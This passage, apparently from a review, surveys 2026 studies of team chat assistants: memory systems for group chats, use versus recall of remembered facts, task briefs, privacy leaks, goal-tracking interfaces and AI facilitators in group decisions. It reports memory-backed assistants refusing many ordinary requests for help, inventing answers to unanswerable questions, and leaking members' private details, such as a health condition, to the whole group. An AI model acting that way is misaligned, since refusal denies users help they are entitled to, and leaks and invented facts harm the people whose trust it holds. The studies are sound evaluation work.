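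| Method | Original test | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 43.2 / 25.2 | 44.6 / 23.4 | 46.2 / 27.1 |
| Embedding search | 38.0 / 23.4 | 34.5 / 20.6 | 35.3 / 19.6 |
| Mem0 | 25.7 / 4.7 | 21.6 / 5.6 | 20.3 / 0.9 |
| A-Mem | 35.1 / 22.4 | 27.1 / 13.1 | 26.6 / 13.1 |
| HippoRAG | 39.7 / 27.1 | 27.0 / 11.2 | 27.1 / 13.1 |

The memory systems still did poorly with newer models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 got one updated fact right out of 107. But the large drop for HippoRAG suggests that something besides model quality changed. Zheng and colleagues fed the memory systems five messages at a time to save money, used a different embedding model and a different judge, and included 30 more unanswerable questions. They did not rerun MemGPT or Hindsight, so nobody has shown how the best system in the original test would do with a stronger model.

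MemGPT's original score also provides little evidence of how well a model can manage its own memory during a conversation, because its archive was loaded without using a language model.

### Larger projects and smaller groups

The chats in GroupMemBench were too long for a model to read in full, so Yang and colleagues could not compare the memory systems with a model that had the whole chat in context. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a test called EverMemBench, which has 2,400 questions about five simulated workplace projects, each about a million tokens long.

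Gemini 3 Flash averaged 72.6% when it read the full conversation and between 52% and 62% with five memory systems. The best of these was EverMemOS, from EverMind, which also built the test. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, scored 37.4% with the full conversation and did better with three of the five memory systems. Selecting passages can therefore help a model that handles long inputs poorly, but a stronger model may lose more from what is left out.

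On EverMemBench's questions about updated rules, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% with full context and 76% to 85% with the memory systems. The questions were multiple-choice, which is easier than writing an answer unaided. Still, the contrast with GroupMemBench shows that memory systems do not always perform poorly on updates.

Even with the whole conversation in context, Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.5% on questions that required several steps, compared with 88.4% when the researchers supplied only the relevant passages. (The paper's abstract gives about 26% as the score with the evidence supplied, which contradicts its detailed results.) On questions about how long something took, the model scored only 54% even with the right passages. Yang and colleagues found that time questions were nearly solved once the search had returned the evidence, but many of their questions asked for a date, while Hu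 and colleagues asked for the interval between two events.

Owolabi tested memory systems on conversations in groups of 4 to 30 friends, relatives, acquaintances or people with shared interests. The conversations were again synthetic, but short enough for a model to read in full. With GPT-4o-mini answering 1,031 questions, four memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18 out of 1. An embedding search of the original messages scored 0.346, and giving the model the full conversation scored 0.370.

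The memory systems fell furthest behind on questions about who had said what, scoring 0.25 to 0.46, compared with 0.82 for searching the original messages. Three of the systems tended to store a remark by Sarah about Mike as a fact about Sarah or about the group. An experimental system that filed each fact under the person it concerned scored 0.78. Owolabi tried a stronger extraction model in only one system, Graphiti, and its overall score did not improve. This suggests that how a system files facts can matter more than which model extracts them.

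Keyword search did much worse in these social groups. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, BM25 answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, HippoRAG 61.3% and full context 71.3%. Most of the answers were only implied by how people behaved, and Owolabi had rejected any question that a keyword search could answer. BM25's success in GroupMemBench therefore doesn't justify using it alone.

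In the reruns by Zheng and colleagues, Mem0 did worse than BM25 on all three tests, even where BM25 did badly. A system that replaces messages with short facts can lose who said something, whom it was about or what was true earlier, and a better answering model can't recover that information. However, all three tests used invented conversations, and none included a commercial team assistant such as Claude Tag, which can search the channel as well as read its notes.

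### Keeping the old date

Zheng and colleagues designed a system, SpeakerMem-R1, to avoid these losses. It keeps every message in its original wording and adds short records that link to the messages they are based on. Each record has separate fields for the source and the owner, and the owner can be the whole group. When something changes, the system writes a new record and keeps the old one, marked as superseded.

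The current record for the launch would give the date as 10 June, with Maya as the source and the group as the owner. It would link to the record for 3 June and to both of Maya's messages. The assistant would use only the latest record to answer a question about the current date, and the whole chain to answer one about the history. It could then give Luis the date and show him that it had changed.

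With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, compared with 44.6% for BM25. On updated facts, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 33.6%. Removing the original messages lowered its overall score more (to 33.2%) than removing the added records did (to 42.0%).

With GPT-5.6 Luna, SpeakerMem-R1 lost its advantage, scoring 42.7% to BM25's 46.2%. On the questions that had an answer, they scored about 39% and 40%. Most of the difference came from the unanswerable questions, which GPT-5.6 Luna correctly declined to answer 72% of the time with BM25 and 58% with SpeakerMem-R1. The extra records may have given the model more loosely related material to build an answer from. For example, if nobody in the channel has mentioned legal approval, a fuller memory could make the assistant more likely to invent it.

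## Does an assistant use what it remembers about a team?

Suppose the assistant has stored the right launch date, 10 June, and gives it when Luis asks. An hour later, Aisha asks for a reminder of what everyone has to finish before the launch, and the assistant posts deadlines counted back from 3 June. Luis's question only required recall, which means stating a fact on request, but Aisha's request required use, which means applying a fact that the request didn't mention.

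Experiments with one-to-one chats show that an assistant can recall a fact about a user but fail to use it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 tasks in which a personal fact should change the answer to a later request. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and asks for a macaron recipe 38 sessions later. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request doesn't resemble the message about the allergy, so a search for similar text misses that message. When asked for such facts, six memory systems could state them in up to 100% of cases, but none applied them more than 14.4% of the time. The same model applied 84.0% of the facts when the researchers put them directly in its input. With a profile that stayed in the input at all times, the figure was 68.8%.

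The researchers discarded any task in which the fact resembled the request, so 14.4% is much lower than a team should expect on ordinary requests. But even with the fact in its input, an assistant may not use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems, some with the whole history in their input, on 1,000 user preferences. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

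### Fifty real group chats

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested recall and use on real conversations, whereas the memory tests in the previous section used invented ones. Its benchmark, GroupAssistBench, contains 80,299 messages from 50 Chinese group chats in an app with a built-in assistant. The groups were planning trips, taking classes, sharing hobbies or coordinating projects.

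In one group of nine, a member proposed meeting at 7:30 on 1 May for a trip. The next day, the group moved the departure to 30 April to avoid the holiday rush, at an extra cost of about ¥50 each. The correct answer to a recall question set before the change is 1 May. Later, the assistant is asked to post a reminder about booking tickets and travel costs, but the request doesn't mention that the date has changed. A good reminder would give the date as 30 April, include all nine travellers and mention that one wants a window seat.

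The researchers wanted requests that depend on the group's history, so they had a model answer each one with and without the earlier messages and kept only the requests where the history improved the answer. The final test has 1,374 recall questions and 1,021 requests for help. Members wrote some of these, and a language model wrote others to cover facts that no member had asked about.

The researchers then tested 14 combinations of model and memory method, giving each the history up to the chosen message and scoring its replies. The groups never saw these replies, so the test can't show whether members would have noticed a mistake or acted on it.

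### How the test scores a reply

For recall questions, the score is the share of the expected facts that the answer contains. Requests for help have no single right answer, so each has its own list of criteria. A reply earns 1 to 3 points for each thing it should do and loses 1 to 3 for each specified mistake:

score = (points earned − points lost) / (points available)

One request was to say who was attending an event and who was staying behind. The criteria were worth 10 points, including 3 for saying that a certain member would stay with the support team and 2 for saying that the five attendees would share one car. The answer from LightMem, a memory system, named one attendee but included suggestions that the member staying behind could join too and that someone could arrange another vehicle. It received 2 points, for a score of 0.2. If it had also broken the group's agreement about progress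 reports, it would have lost 2 points and scored zero.

The penalties come from real complaints. In five groups, the researchers collected 423 negative messages that directly followed a reply from the assistant. A language model kept the 97 that corrected the assistant about the members or their plans, such as "not three, I did four sheets". In 24 of these, members said the assistant had distorted a fact; in 23, that it had misread a member's current situation; in 21, that it had ignored an agreement or something it should have known about a member; in 17, that it had contradicted an earlier statement or a settled plan; and in 12, that it had used outdated information.

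These complaints are rare evidence of how a team assistant fails in actual use. They can't show whether memory errors are more common than other errors, because the filter removed disputes about general knowledge. They also include only errors that a member noticed and bothered to correct.

### Good recall, poor help

The table shows the average scores for 11 of the 14 combinations. The last column covers only requests in which a relevant fact had changed. All the search methods and memory systems used GPT-5.6 Terra to write their replies, so the third row is the fairest comparison for them.

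| Method | Recall | Use | Use after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.669 | 0.469 | 0.374 |
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.628 | 0.428 | 0.371 |
| Full context, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.570 | 0.431 | 0.303 |
| BM25 | 0.539 | 0.370 | 0.230 |
| Embedding search | 0.529 | 0.362 | 0.242 |
| EverMemOS | 0.621 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| xMemory | 0.546 | 0.203 | 0.220 |
| MemoryOS | 0.513 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
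| A-Mem | 0.454 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| Mem0 | 0.370 | 0.245 | 0.172 |
| LightMem | 0.227 | 0.139 | 0.094 |

EverMemOS scored higher than full context on recall (0.621 to 0.570) but much lower on use (0.247 to 0.431). A team that chose a product by its recall score would prefer EverMemOS to a plain keyword search (BM25), although the keyword search was much more helpful. Both simple searches beat every memory system on use. The amount of text doesn't explain this, because EverMemOS supplied about 21,000 tokens per request and BM25 about 11,000.

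Refusals may account for much of EverMemOS's low score. Three people checked a sample of 60 of its replies to requests for help, 25 of which were refusals. The sample was split equally among requests that depended on one fact, several facts and a changed fact. With that mix, the published scores average about 0.22 for EverMemOS and 0.41 for full context. If the refusals scored zero, the other replies would average about 0.39, close to the full-context score. The estimate is rough, and EverMemOS may have declined the harder requests.

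GPT-5.6 Sol graded the replies. It agreed with the majority of the human checkers on 89.3% of the criteria, about as often as they agreed with one another. Its scores averaged 0.13 lower than theirs, so the low scores in the table partly reflect strict grading. But the model and the human checkers ranked the three methods in the sample in the same order.

### Why remembered facts go unused

A lower score for use than for recall could just mean that the requests were harder. To compare the two more directly, Hu and colleagues found 497 facts that one question asked for and another request in the same group required. The memory systems recalled but failed to use 21% to 27% of these facts, compared with 11% to 16% for models with full context.

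When the memory systems failed to use a fact they had recalled, 36% of the time the fact had never reached the model. A recall question usually mentions the information needed, but a request for help often doesn't. A search based on "When do we leave?" finds the departure date, but one based on "post a reminder about the tickets" may not. The rate at which facts reached the model rose from 62% to 83% when the request shared more words with the stored fact.

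In the other 64%, the fact was in the model's input but the reply didn't reflect it. The strict grading inflates this share, since the grader sometimes overlooked facts that a reply had stated in different words. Hu and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would remove about a seventh of these cases, but the rest would still outnumber the cases where the fact was missing from the input. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of dialogue with fictional characters, found a similar division with its own memory system. In 36 of the 100 failed replies the researchers examined, the fact had not reached the model.

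Requests from group members were harder than those written for the test. When a fact was already in the input, memory systems used it for 51% of the test-written requests but only 30% of the members' own. With full context, the figures were 71% and 58%. Both kinds of request shared about as many words with the facts they depended on. Hu and colleagues think members' requests are harder because they often don't mention the subject the fact relates to, while test-written requests are at least about that subject. Tests with artificial requests may therefore overestimate how well an assistant will serve a real group.

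How much of its information an assistant uses also depends on the model. With full context, GPT-5.6 Terra used 66% of the facts in its input, Claude Sonnet 5 used 72% and DeepSeek V4 Flash used 79%. With EverMemOS, GPT-5.6 Terra used only slightly less, 61% to 62%. A team whose assistant doesn't use information it clearly has may gain more from changing the model than from changing the memory system. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise concludes that a system must store information, find it at the right moment and apply it, and that adding a memory system doesn't guarantee a benefit.

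### Two additions to the memory

Hu and colleagues designed one remedy for each cause. Before the model replies, relational evidence refinement groups search results about the same people, events or decisions, puts them in order, marks updates and conflicts, and looks for related items that the search missed. In the launch channel, it would group Maya's two messages, note that the second replaces the first, and perhaps add Tom's message about the payment tests.

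Assistance constraint binding turns the retrieved facts into conditions that the reply must meet. Each condition records whom the fact concerns, how far it extends, whether it is still current, whether it applies to this request, and an exact quotation from the source. Software checks that the quotation is real and removes conditions that don't apply. For Aisha's reminder, one condition would be that the launch is on 10 June for the whole team, with Maya's message as evidence.

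The table shows the effect on the use score. The last column is calculated from the published gains.

| System | Alone | With refinement | With binding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| xMemory | 0.203 | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| LightMem | 0.139 | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.209 |

Refinement helped LightMem most, as expected, because 74% of its unused facts had never reached the model. Binding helped more for EverMemOS and xMemory, where most unused facts were already in the input. This pattern supports the two-cause explanation, but the gains are modest. Even with both additions, all three systems scored well below the 0.370 achieved by an ordinary keyword search.

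Refinement could also raise scores without finding missing facts. With EverMemOS, for requests that depended on several facts, it reduced the share of necessary messages in the input from about 65% to 52%, but the score rose slightly, probably because refinement arranged the evidence better or removed distractions. An assistant could do this with the results of any search, but Hu and colleagues did not report adding either method to BM25.

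### What memory costs

Full context gave the best help when the same model wrote the replies, but the model had to read about 52,000 tokens for each request. Memory systems cost more to set up but less per request. The number of requests needed to recover the initial cost is:

initial cost / (full-context cost per request − memory system's cost per request)

For EverMemOS, this is $706 / ($0.1088 − $0.0454), or about 11,100 requests. The table gives costs for all 50 groups together, with GPT-5.6 Terra writing the replies.

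| Method | Initial cost | Cost per request | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | $0 | 10.9 cents | – |
| BM25 | $0 | 2.5 cents | 0 |
| Embedding search | $0.20 | 2.3 cents | 3 |
| Mem0 | $233 | 0.6 cents | 2,270 |
| EverMemOS | $706 | 4.5 cents | 11,138 |
| A-Mem | $1,315 | 1.5 cents | 13,954 |

Across 50 groups, EverMemOS would need about 223 requests per group to break even with full context, which a channel making five requests each working day would reach in about nine weeks. In practice, the history keeps growing, so EverMemOS has to process new messages and full-context requests keep getting longer.

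BM25 is better value than full context on these figures. It achieved 86% of full context's use score for less than a quarter of the cost. Full context is worth the extra money if the history fits in the context window and mistakes would be serious, particularly when plans change. On those requests, BM25 scored only 0.230, compared with 0.303 for full context.

### Writing a brief for one task

An assistant can also skip the stored memory and study the message history when a task arrives. *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GroupBrief that does this in two steps. First, a model searches the messages for up to ten rounds, and it can use each result to choose the next search. It can search by keyword, open a thread, or look up what one person wrote. Then the model writes a brief that covers decisions, who is responsible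 for what, disagreements, and changes that someone may have missed. The assistant reads this brief privately before it helps the team.

For the launch, the brief might record that Maya moved the date to 10 June, Tom and Aisha agreed, and Luis has not acknowledged the change. The assistant would then have a reason to put the new date in Aisha's reminder and make sure Luis saw it. Luis may have read the message without replying, so the brief should present a missed message only as a possibility.

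Tan and colleagues tested GroupBrief on 1,351 requests in invented workplace histories. They compared each brief with a list of points it should contain, 9,975 in all, and gave each point full, half or no credit depending on how completely the brief stated it. With GPT-5.4 mini, GroupBrief covered 32.54% of the points, compared with 24.94% when the model wrote a brief from the full history. Hindsight, the best of the memory systems, covered 31.95%. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, GroupBrief covered 53.24%.

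GroupBrief was much better at describing what had happened than at anticipating problems. With GPT-5.4 mini, it covered 45% of the points about past decisions and responsibilities, but only 17% of those about likely trouble ahead. The section for unacknowledged changes, which would have warned the assistant about Luis, was empty in 197 of the 289 briefs in one sample.

Better instructions helped one model considerably. An automated search revised GroupBrief's instructions to require details such as the status of each decision and the reason for it. On projects that the search hadn't used, GPT-5.6 Luna's coverage rose from 38.41% to 51.30%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose by only 2.5 points. Because the search optimised the instructions for coverage, part of the gain may come from matching the grader's criteria.

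Tan and colleagues tested whether a brief would help in practice by simulating a coordinator who could read messages and contact colleagues, with GPT-5.4 mini playing every role. Another model compared the results with and without a brief, and rated the coordinator with GroupBrief better 62% of the time when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the brief and 68% when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote it with the improved instructions. If the brief made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

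These percentages leave out comparisons in which the judge's verdict changed when the order of the two results changed. In a similar test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this rule removed 210 of 1,351 comparisons. Coverage was a poor guide to preference. Briefs based on Mem0 covered only 14% of the points, but the judge still preferred them to no brief 60% of the time. A fairly incomplete brief may provide most of the benefit, or the judge may be unable to tell good briefs from mediocre ones.

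The whole evaluation depended on language models. GPT-5.5 wrote the requests and many of the reference points, and no person reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the briefs, including its own. Qwen3.8-27B, from another company, scored nearly as well at 50.89%, so any bias by the judge towards its own briefs was probably limited. The results are good evidence that searching with a particular task in mind recovers more of a synthetic history than a single reading does, but they don't show that a real team would work better with this kind of search.

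### When the assistant reveals too much

An assistant that applies more of what it remembers may also reveal things that a member told it privately. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested this on 562 synthetic workplace group chats in which an assistant spoke for one member of a 20-person team. In one chat, a colleague asks Daniel's assistant who can take the weekend shift. The assistant's notes say that Daniel has a health condition that makes regular weekend work difficult, and that he has discussed it with a few colleagues. The assistant should reply that Daniel is mainly available on weekdays, without giving the reason, because that would disclose his condition to everyone in the chat.

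The researchers counted a reply as useful if it applied at least one relevant preference or limit from the notes. They tried two sets of extra instructions: a strict order to protect privacy and a step-by-step check of what the reply would disclose. The table shows the percentage of replies that leaked private information and the percentage that were useful.

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 leaked | GPT-5.5 useful | Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked | Gemini 2.5 Pro useful |
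|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 49.0% | 82.0% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Strict order | 9.3% | 65.8% | 9.2% | 65.8% |
| Step-by-step check | 12.9% | 71.9% | 17.9% | 73.7% |

Both defences prevented most leaks by GPT-5.5 but made its replies less useful. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the step-by-step check halved the leaks with almost no loss of usefulness. The smaller open models leaked in more than half of the chats without extra instructions, which is a concern for organisations that run them on their own computers to protect privacy.

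Groups made the problem worse for most models. In a separate comparison, the instructions said who should not learn the private information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of replies when it believed one such person would read the reply, and in 27% when it was addressing the group. Follow-up questions suggested that the causes differed between models. The Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The stronger models mostly knew who was there, but misjudged what was suitable to share with the whole group, or judged it correctly and leaked the information anyway.

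A shared memory can also expose information to the wrong person. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, gave each member of an invented team an assistant and tested the assistants on tasks such as scheduling and assigning work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding a private memory for each assistant and a shared one for all of them increased the share of necessary information they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. But the share of restricted facts that reached someone who shouldn't have them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. *GateMem* (2026) tested whether systems with shared memory enforce access limits and delete information on request, and found that even those with competitive recall were unreliable in such settings.

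In tests by Gupta and colleagues with a single assistant for the whole team, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked private details mostly when they were attached to something the task required. It passed on 36% of these details, such as the medical appointment that explained why a person was busy at ten, but only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. Leaks fell substantially when the researchers supplied a version of the information without the private detail and marked the original as sensitive. A product would have to make that separation itself, ideally before storing anything in shared memory. If Luis has a medical appointment on the morning of 10 June, the team's shared notes need to record only that he is unavailable until noon.

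## Do shared summaries and visible goals keep a conversation on track?

If the assistant's notes wrongly give the launch date as 3 June, the team can correct the error before the next reminder only if someone can see the notes. A recap written for the model, or a private brief like GroupBrief's, can be wrong without anyone in the channel knowing. Other designs show people what the assistant has recorded, and some let them change it.

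### Marking which goals a reply has met

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat window that lists what the user has asked for and marks whether each reply delivers it. A language model separate from the one in the chat does this in three stages. It first picks out the goals in the user's message, which can be questions, requests, offers or suggestions. It then merges them with the existing list by combining similar goals, replacing old goals that new ones contradict, and keeping the rest as they are. Finally, it compares the reply with the list and labels each goal as confirmed, contradicted or ignored.

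The labels appear under the reply as green, red and yellow marks. Clicking a mark opens an explanation that quotes the relevant part of the reply. Users can also mark a goal as complete, restore an earlier one, or lock a goal so that the software can't merge it.

In the launch thread, the merging stage should replace 3 June with 10 June. OnGoal treats suggestions as goals, which makes sense when one user is talking to one model. In a channel, though, Aisha's suggestion of 17 June could replace Maya's date. Maya would at least be able to see the wrong date on the screen.

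Coscia and colleagues tested OnGoal with 20 people in one-to-one chats. Each had 15 minutes to produce an article that satisfied two imaginary bosses. One boss wanted storytelling and rich imagery, and the other wanted formal language and facts. Half the participants used OnGoal, and half used a plain chat window that listed the same six goals but didn't mark the replies.

| Average | Plain chat | OnGoal |
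|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Effort of reviewing earlier replies | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Goals confirmed, of six | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Goals contradicted | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Goals ignored | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| User's own rating of whether a reply met a goal, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

OnGoal made the work feel easier, and its users thought the replies met their goals better, but the replies met no more of the goals than they did without it. The marks may have drawn users' attention to things they had missed, as one participant said after changing a "no" to a "yes", or may simply have persuaded them that the goals were met. The paper's summary says that OnGoal users spent less time, but they spent less time only on reading and more on checking, and the average times for reading, evaluating and reviewing add up to about 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without it.

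The counts of contradicted and ignored goals measure context errors directly but roughly, because they came from OnGoal's own evaluation stage. Users rated that stage's accuracy at only 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the stage that picks out goals. The researchers also switched off the controls for adding, locking and completing goals, and the six goals never changed. The study therefore tested whether seeing the software's assessment helps users, but not whether they benefit from correcting its list of goals after a change of plan.

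### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which some people could correct an AI assistant. The assistant, running on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, another could approve or change each action as the assistant carried out the plan, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

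The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. The last column gives the averages for the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Original plan | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set and change alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

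Editing significantly lowered the quality of four plans, including all three that were already perfect. It improved only the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step even though the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The assistant never completed both transactions with the original plan, but did so for 10% to 13% of participants when they could edit it. On the alarm task, the assistant succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan, but 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it.

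Editing did so little good because people seldom recognised a bad plan. In the groups that couldn't edit, only 3% to 21% of participants distrusted the plan when it was faulty. Checking individual actions worked better on one task, in which the assistant often chose a Japanese itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could step in at that point. They had to compare one choice with the request, which is easier than looking for a fault in a plausible plan.

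GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a newer model would probably write fewer faulty plans, so editing them would be less likely to help and more likely to introduce errors. But Maya might edit better than the participants did, because she knows when her own product launches, while they were working on someone else's errands.

### Notes that the whole team can edit

Shared notes, like those of Microsoft's Facilitator and Claude Tag, extend this idea to a group by letting any colleague correct them. Participants in the experiments with OnGoal and editable plans each worked alone, so the results don't show how well this works in a group.

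A group is more likely than one person to include somebody who knows the right date, but also somebody who remembers an old one. Luis, remembering Maya's first message, might wrongly change 10 June to 3 June. If 90% of the notes start out right, editors improve them overall only if they are more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong note as to spoil a right one. Luis's mistake would be easier to spot and reverse if the page showed who changed an entry and linked to the message that justifies the change.

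The correction also has to reach the model. If the harness keeps sending an old copy, the team will see 10 June on the page but still get reminders for 3 June.

### Three experiments with live groups

Other researchers have put an assistant into a live discussion to summarise what people say and steer how they say it. These experiments mainly measured what the groups discussed, what they decided and what they thought of the assistant. Those measures would not detect a context error, such as a summary that attributed a remark to the wrong person, unless it changed the outcome.

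Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups. Five people in each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. The task was a "hidden profile", in which each person has only some of the facts and those facts favor the wrong choice. If each advantage of a city adds a point and each drawback subtracts one, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But on the facts any one person held, the runner-up led by 3 to 1 or 3 to 2. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, and some had another participant as a facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

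In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to find the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early consensus, but it didn't have the candidates' ratings. It posted to everyone in one third of the groups, messaged each member privately in another third, and was absent from the rest.

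In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide money among charities. The task had no right answer, and $7,200 in real donations was at stake. The first study, with 204 people, compared three models. The second, with 675, compared a facilitator that mainly summarised, one that looked for problems such as premature agreement, and no facilitator. The table shows the effects of an assistant compared with no help, unless it names another comparison.

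| | City task | Hiring task | Charity task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared | 2.9 more facts, of 30 | Private facts about the best candidate, of 6: 1.7 without help, 1.9 with private messages, 2.3 with shared ones | No comparable measure |
| Decision | Best city chosen by 31% of groups without help, 23% with GPT-4o (no significant difference) | Best candidate chosen unanimously by 32.6% without help, 56.5% with either kind of assistant | No significant change in agreement |
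| Ratings | Better than a human facilitator at drawing out and combining information, but more distracting | Shared assistant rated above private one on seven of eight questions | Most preferred having a facilitator |

### Why the decisions improved in only one of them

GPT-4o did get more people to contribute in the city task. Every member supplied at least one fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But the extra facts seldom changed which city looked best. If each group had added up the advantages and drawbacks it mentioned, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, compared with 60% of those without help. The actual figures were far lower in both cases, because groups gave too much weight to facts about the city they had favoured from the start.

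The hiring task was easier. Each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so the group began with a disagreement rather than a shared mistake. Córdova and colleagues also told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, while the people choosing a city had to decide for themselves how much humidity matters.

The two experiments also defined success differently. A majority was enough in the city task, but a hiring group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times as high in groups with an assistant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and persuaded the third. That would also explain how private messages improved decisions without clearly increasing the information shared.

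Córdova and colleagues partly credit their assistant, which spoke when the discussion seemed to need it and could challenge an early favourite. This is plausible, but their experiment also used a newer model, smaller groups and a bonus for agreeing on the right answer. Neither experiment tested different timing or compared the same assistant with and without its counter-arguments, so the cause remains uncertain.

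Agreement had little room to improve in the charity task because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after the first discussion. The assistant still seems to have affected where the money went. The two facilitators in the second study lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 3.8 and 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the summaries made unusual proposals from individual members seem more established by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating.

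A launch summary could have the same effect if it listed 3 June, 10 June and 17 June as "dates discussed". The list would accurately reflect the thread, but someone who read only the summary might think the decision was still open.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what the charity facilitators did. Many praised them for making sure that everyone was heard, but messages were no more evenly divided among participants than without a facilitator. Participants also sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. The summarising facilitator wrote 186 words on average, more than the three people combined (128), and 71 participants wanted it to interrupt less.

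### A facilitator and a peer in an escape room

An assistant that contributes its own ideas can disrupt a team more than one that only organises the discussion. Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, compared the two types of assistant with 24 people at a Honda research institute. Six groups of four had 20 minutes for each of three escape-room puzzles. The clues were on two screens, so people had to talk to combine them.

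Each group worked once without an assistant, once with a facilitator called Fiona and once with a peer called Ava. Fiona summarised the conversation every three minutes, gave time reminders and suggested how to divide the work. Ava offered an idea every three minutes and answered typed questions. Ava did not have the solutions, and only about half of its ideas linked the right clues.

On average, groups did best with Fiona and worst with Ava. The published averages, which appear to be ranks among the 18 sessions rather than points, are 14.5 with Fiona, 9.3 without an assistant and 4.7 with Ava. Only the difference between Fiona and Ava was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that either assistant was better or worse than none. Workload was clearly higher with Ava than in the other two conditions.

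Participants, however, said Ava had done more for their coordination, and nobody credited Fiona's features for the higher scores. They often found Fiona's summaries late or redundant, while Ava's well-timed hints were easy to remember. One group attributed most of its progress to Ava's hints.

In interviews, participants described three problems with Ava. The most common, reported by 14 of the 24, was that its contributions interrupted the work. Some groups stopped testing their own ideas to work out what Ava meant.

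Trust also rose too high and then collapsed. One participant said of Ava, "I just trusted her completely", although Ava had given no reasons for its answer. Another was impressed by Ava's first idea but lost confidence when a colleague solved the same puzzle more simply. Distrust could also carry over to a different assistant, as when a participant who had worked with Ava in the previous round discouraged teammates from even looking at Fiona's summaries.

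The third problem was siloed communication, in which people exchange information separately and the rest of the group misses it. Some participants typed questions to Ava without telling the others, who then had to ask what it had said. Seven said they participated less in the group as a result. Posting every question and answer in one channel would avoid this problem, but it could easily return if team members also consulted the assistant in private messages.

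### When should the assistant speak?

Fiona and Ava followed a timetable, as GPT-4o did in the city task, so they could interrupt a good exchange or intervene after the problem had passed. The hiring assistant was designed to avoid both. After new messages, a model scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to post a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a counter-argument. If the highest score was above 70, the assistant wrote that type of message. If someone posted while it was writing, the software discarded the draft and started again.

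Asking a large model about every message is expensive. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small model with 4 billion parameters to decide when to speak. It reads the last 20 messages and chooses between staying silent and five kinds of contribution, one of which is correcting a fact. If it chooses to contribute, another small model removes personal details from the messages, and only then does GPT-4o write the reply. For a channel with 1,500 messages a day, the researchers estimate that this cuts the yearly input from about 2 billion tokens to 0.66 billion.

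Shen and colleagues trained and tested the small model on excerpts from nearly 50 real group chats. It chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% for GPT-4o and 86.4% for human judges. GPT-4o scored slightly below the 59.3% for random guessing, but this partly reflects how the test was labelled. They deliberately labelled the excerpts to err towards speaking too often, so that the system would miss fewer opportunities. The scores for random guessing imply that speaking was the right answer about 64% of the time. A model that tends to stay silent does badly on such a test, though a busy team might prefer it.

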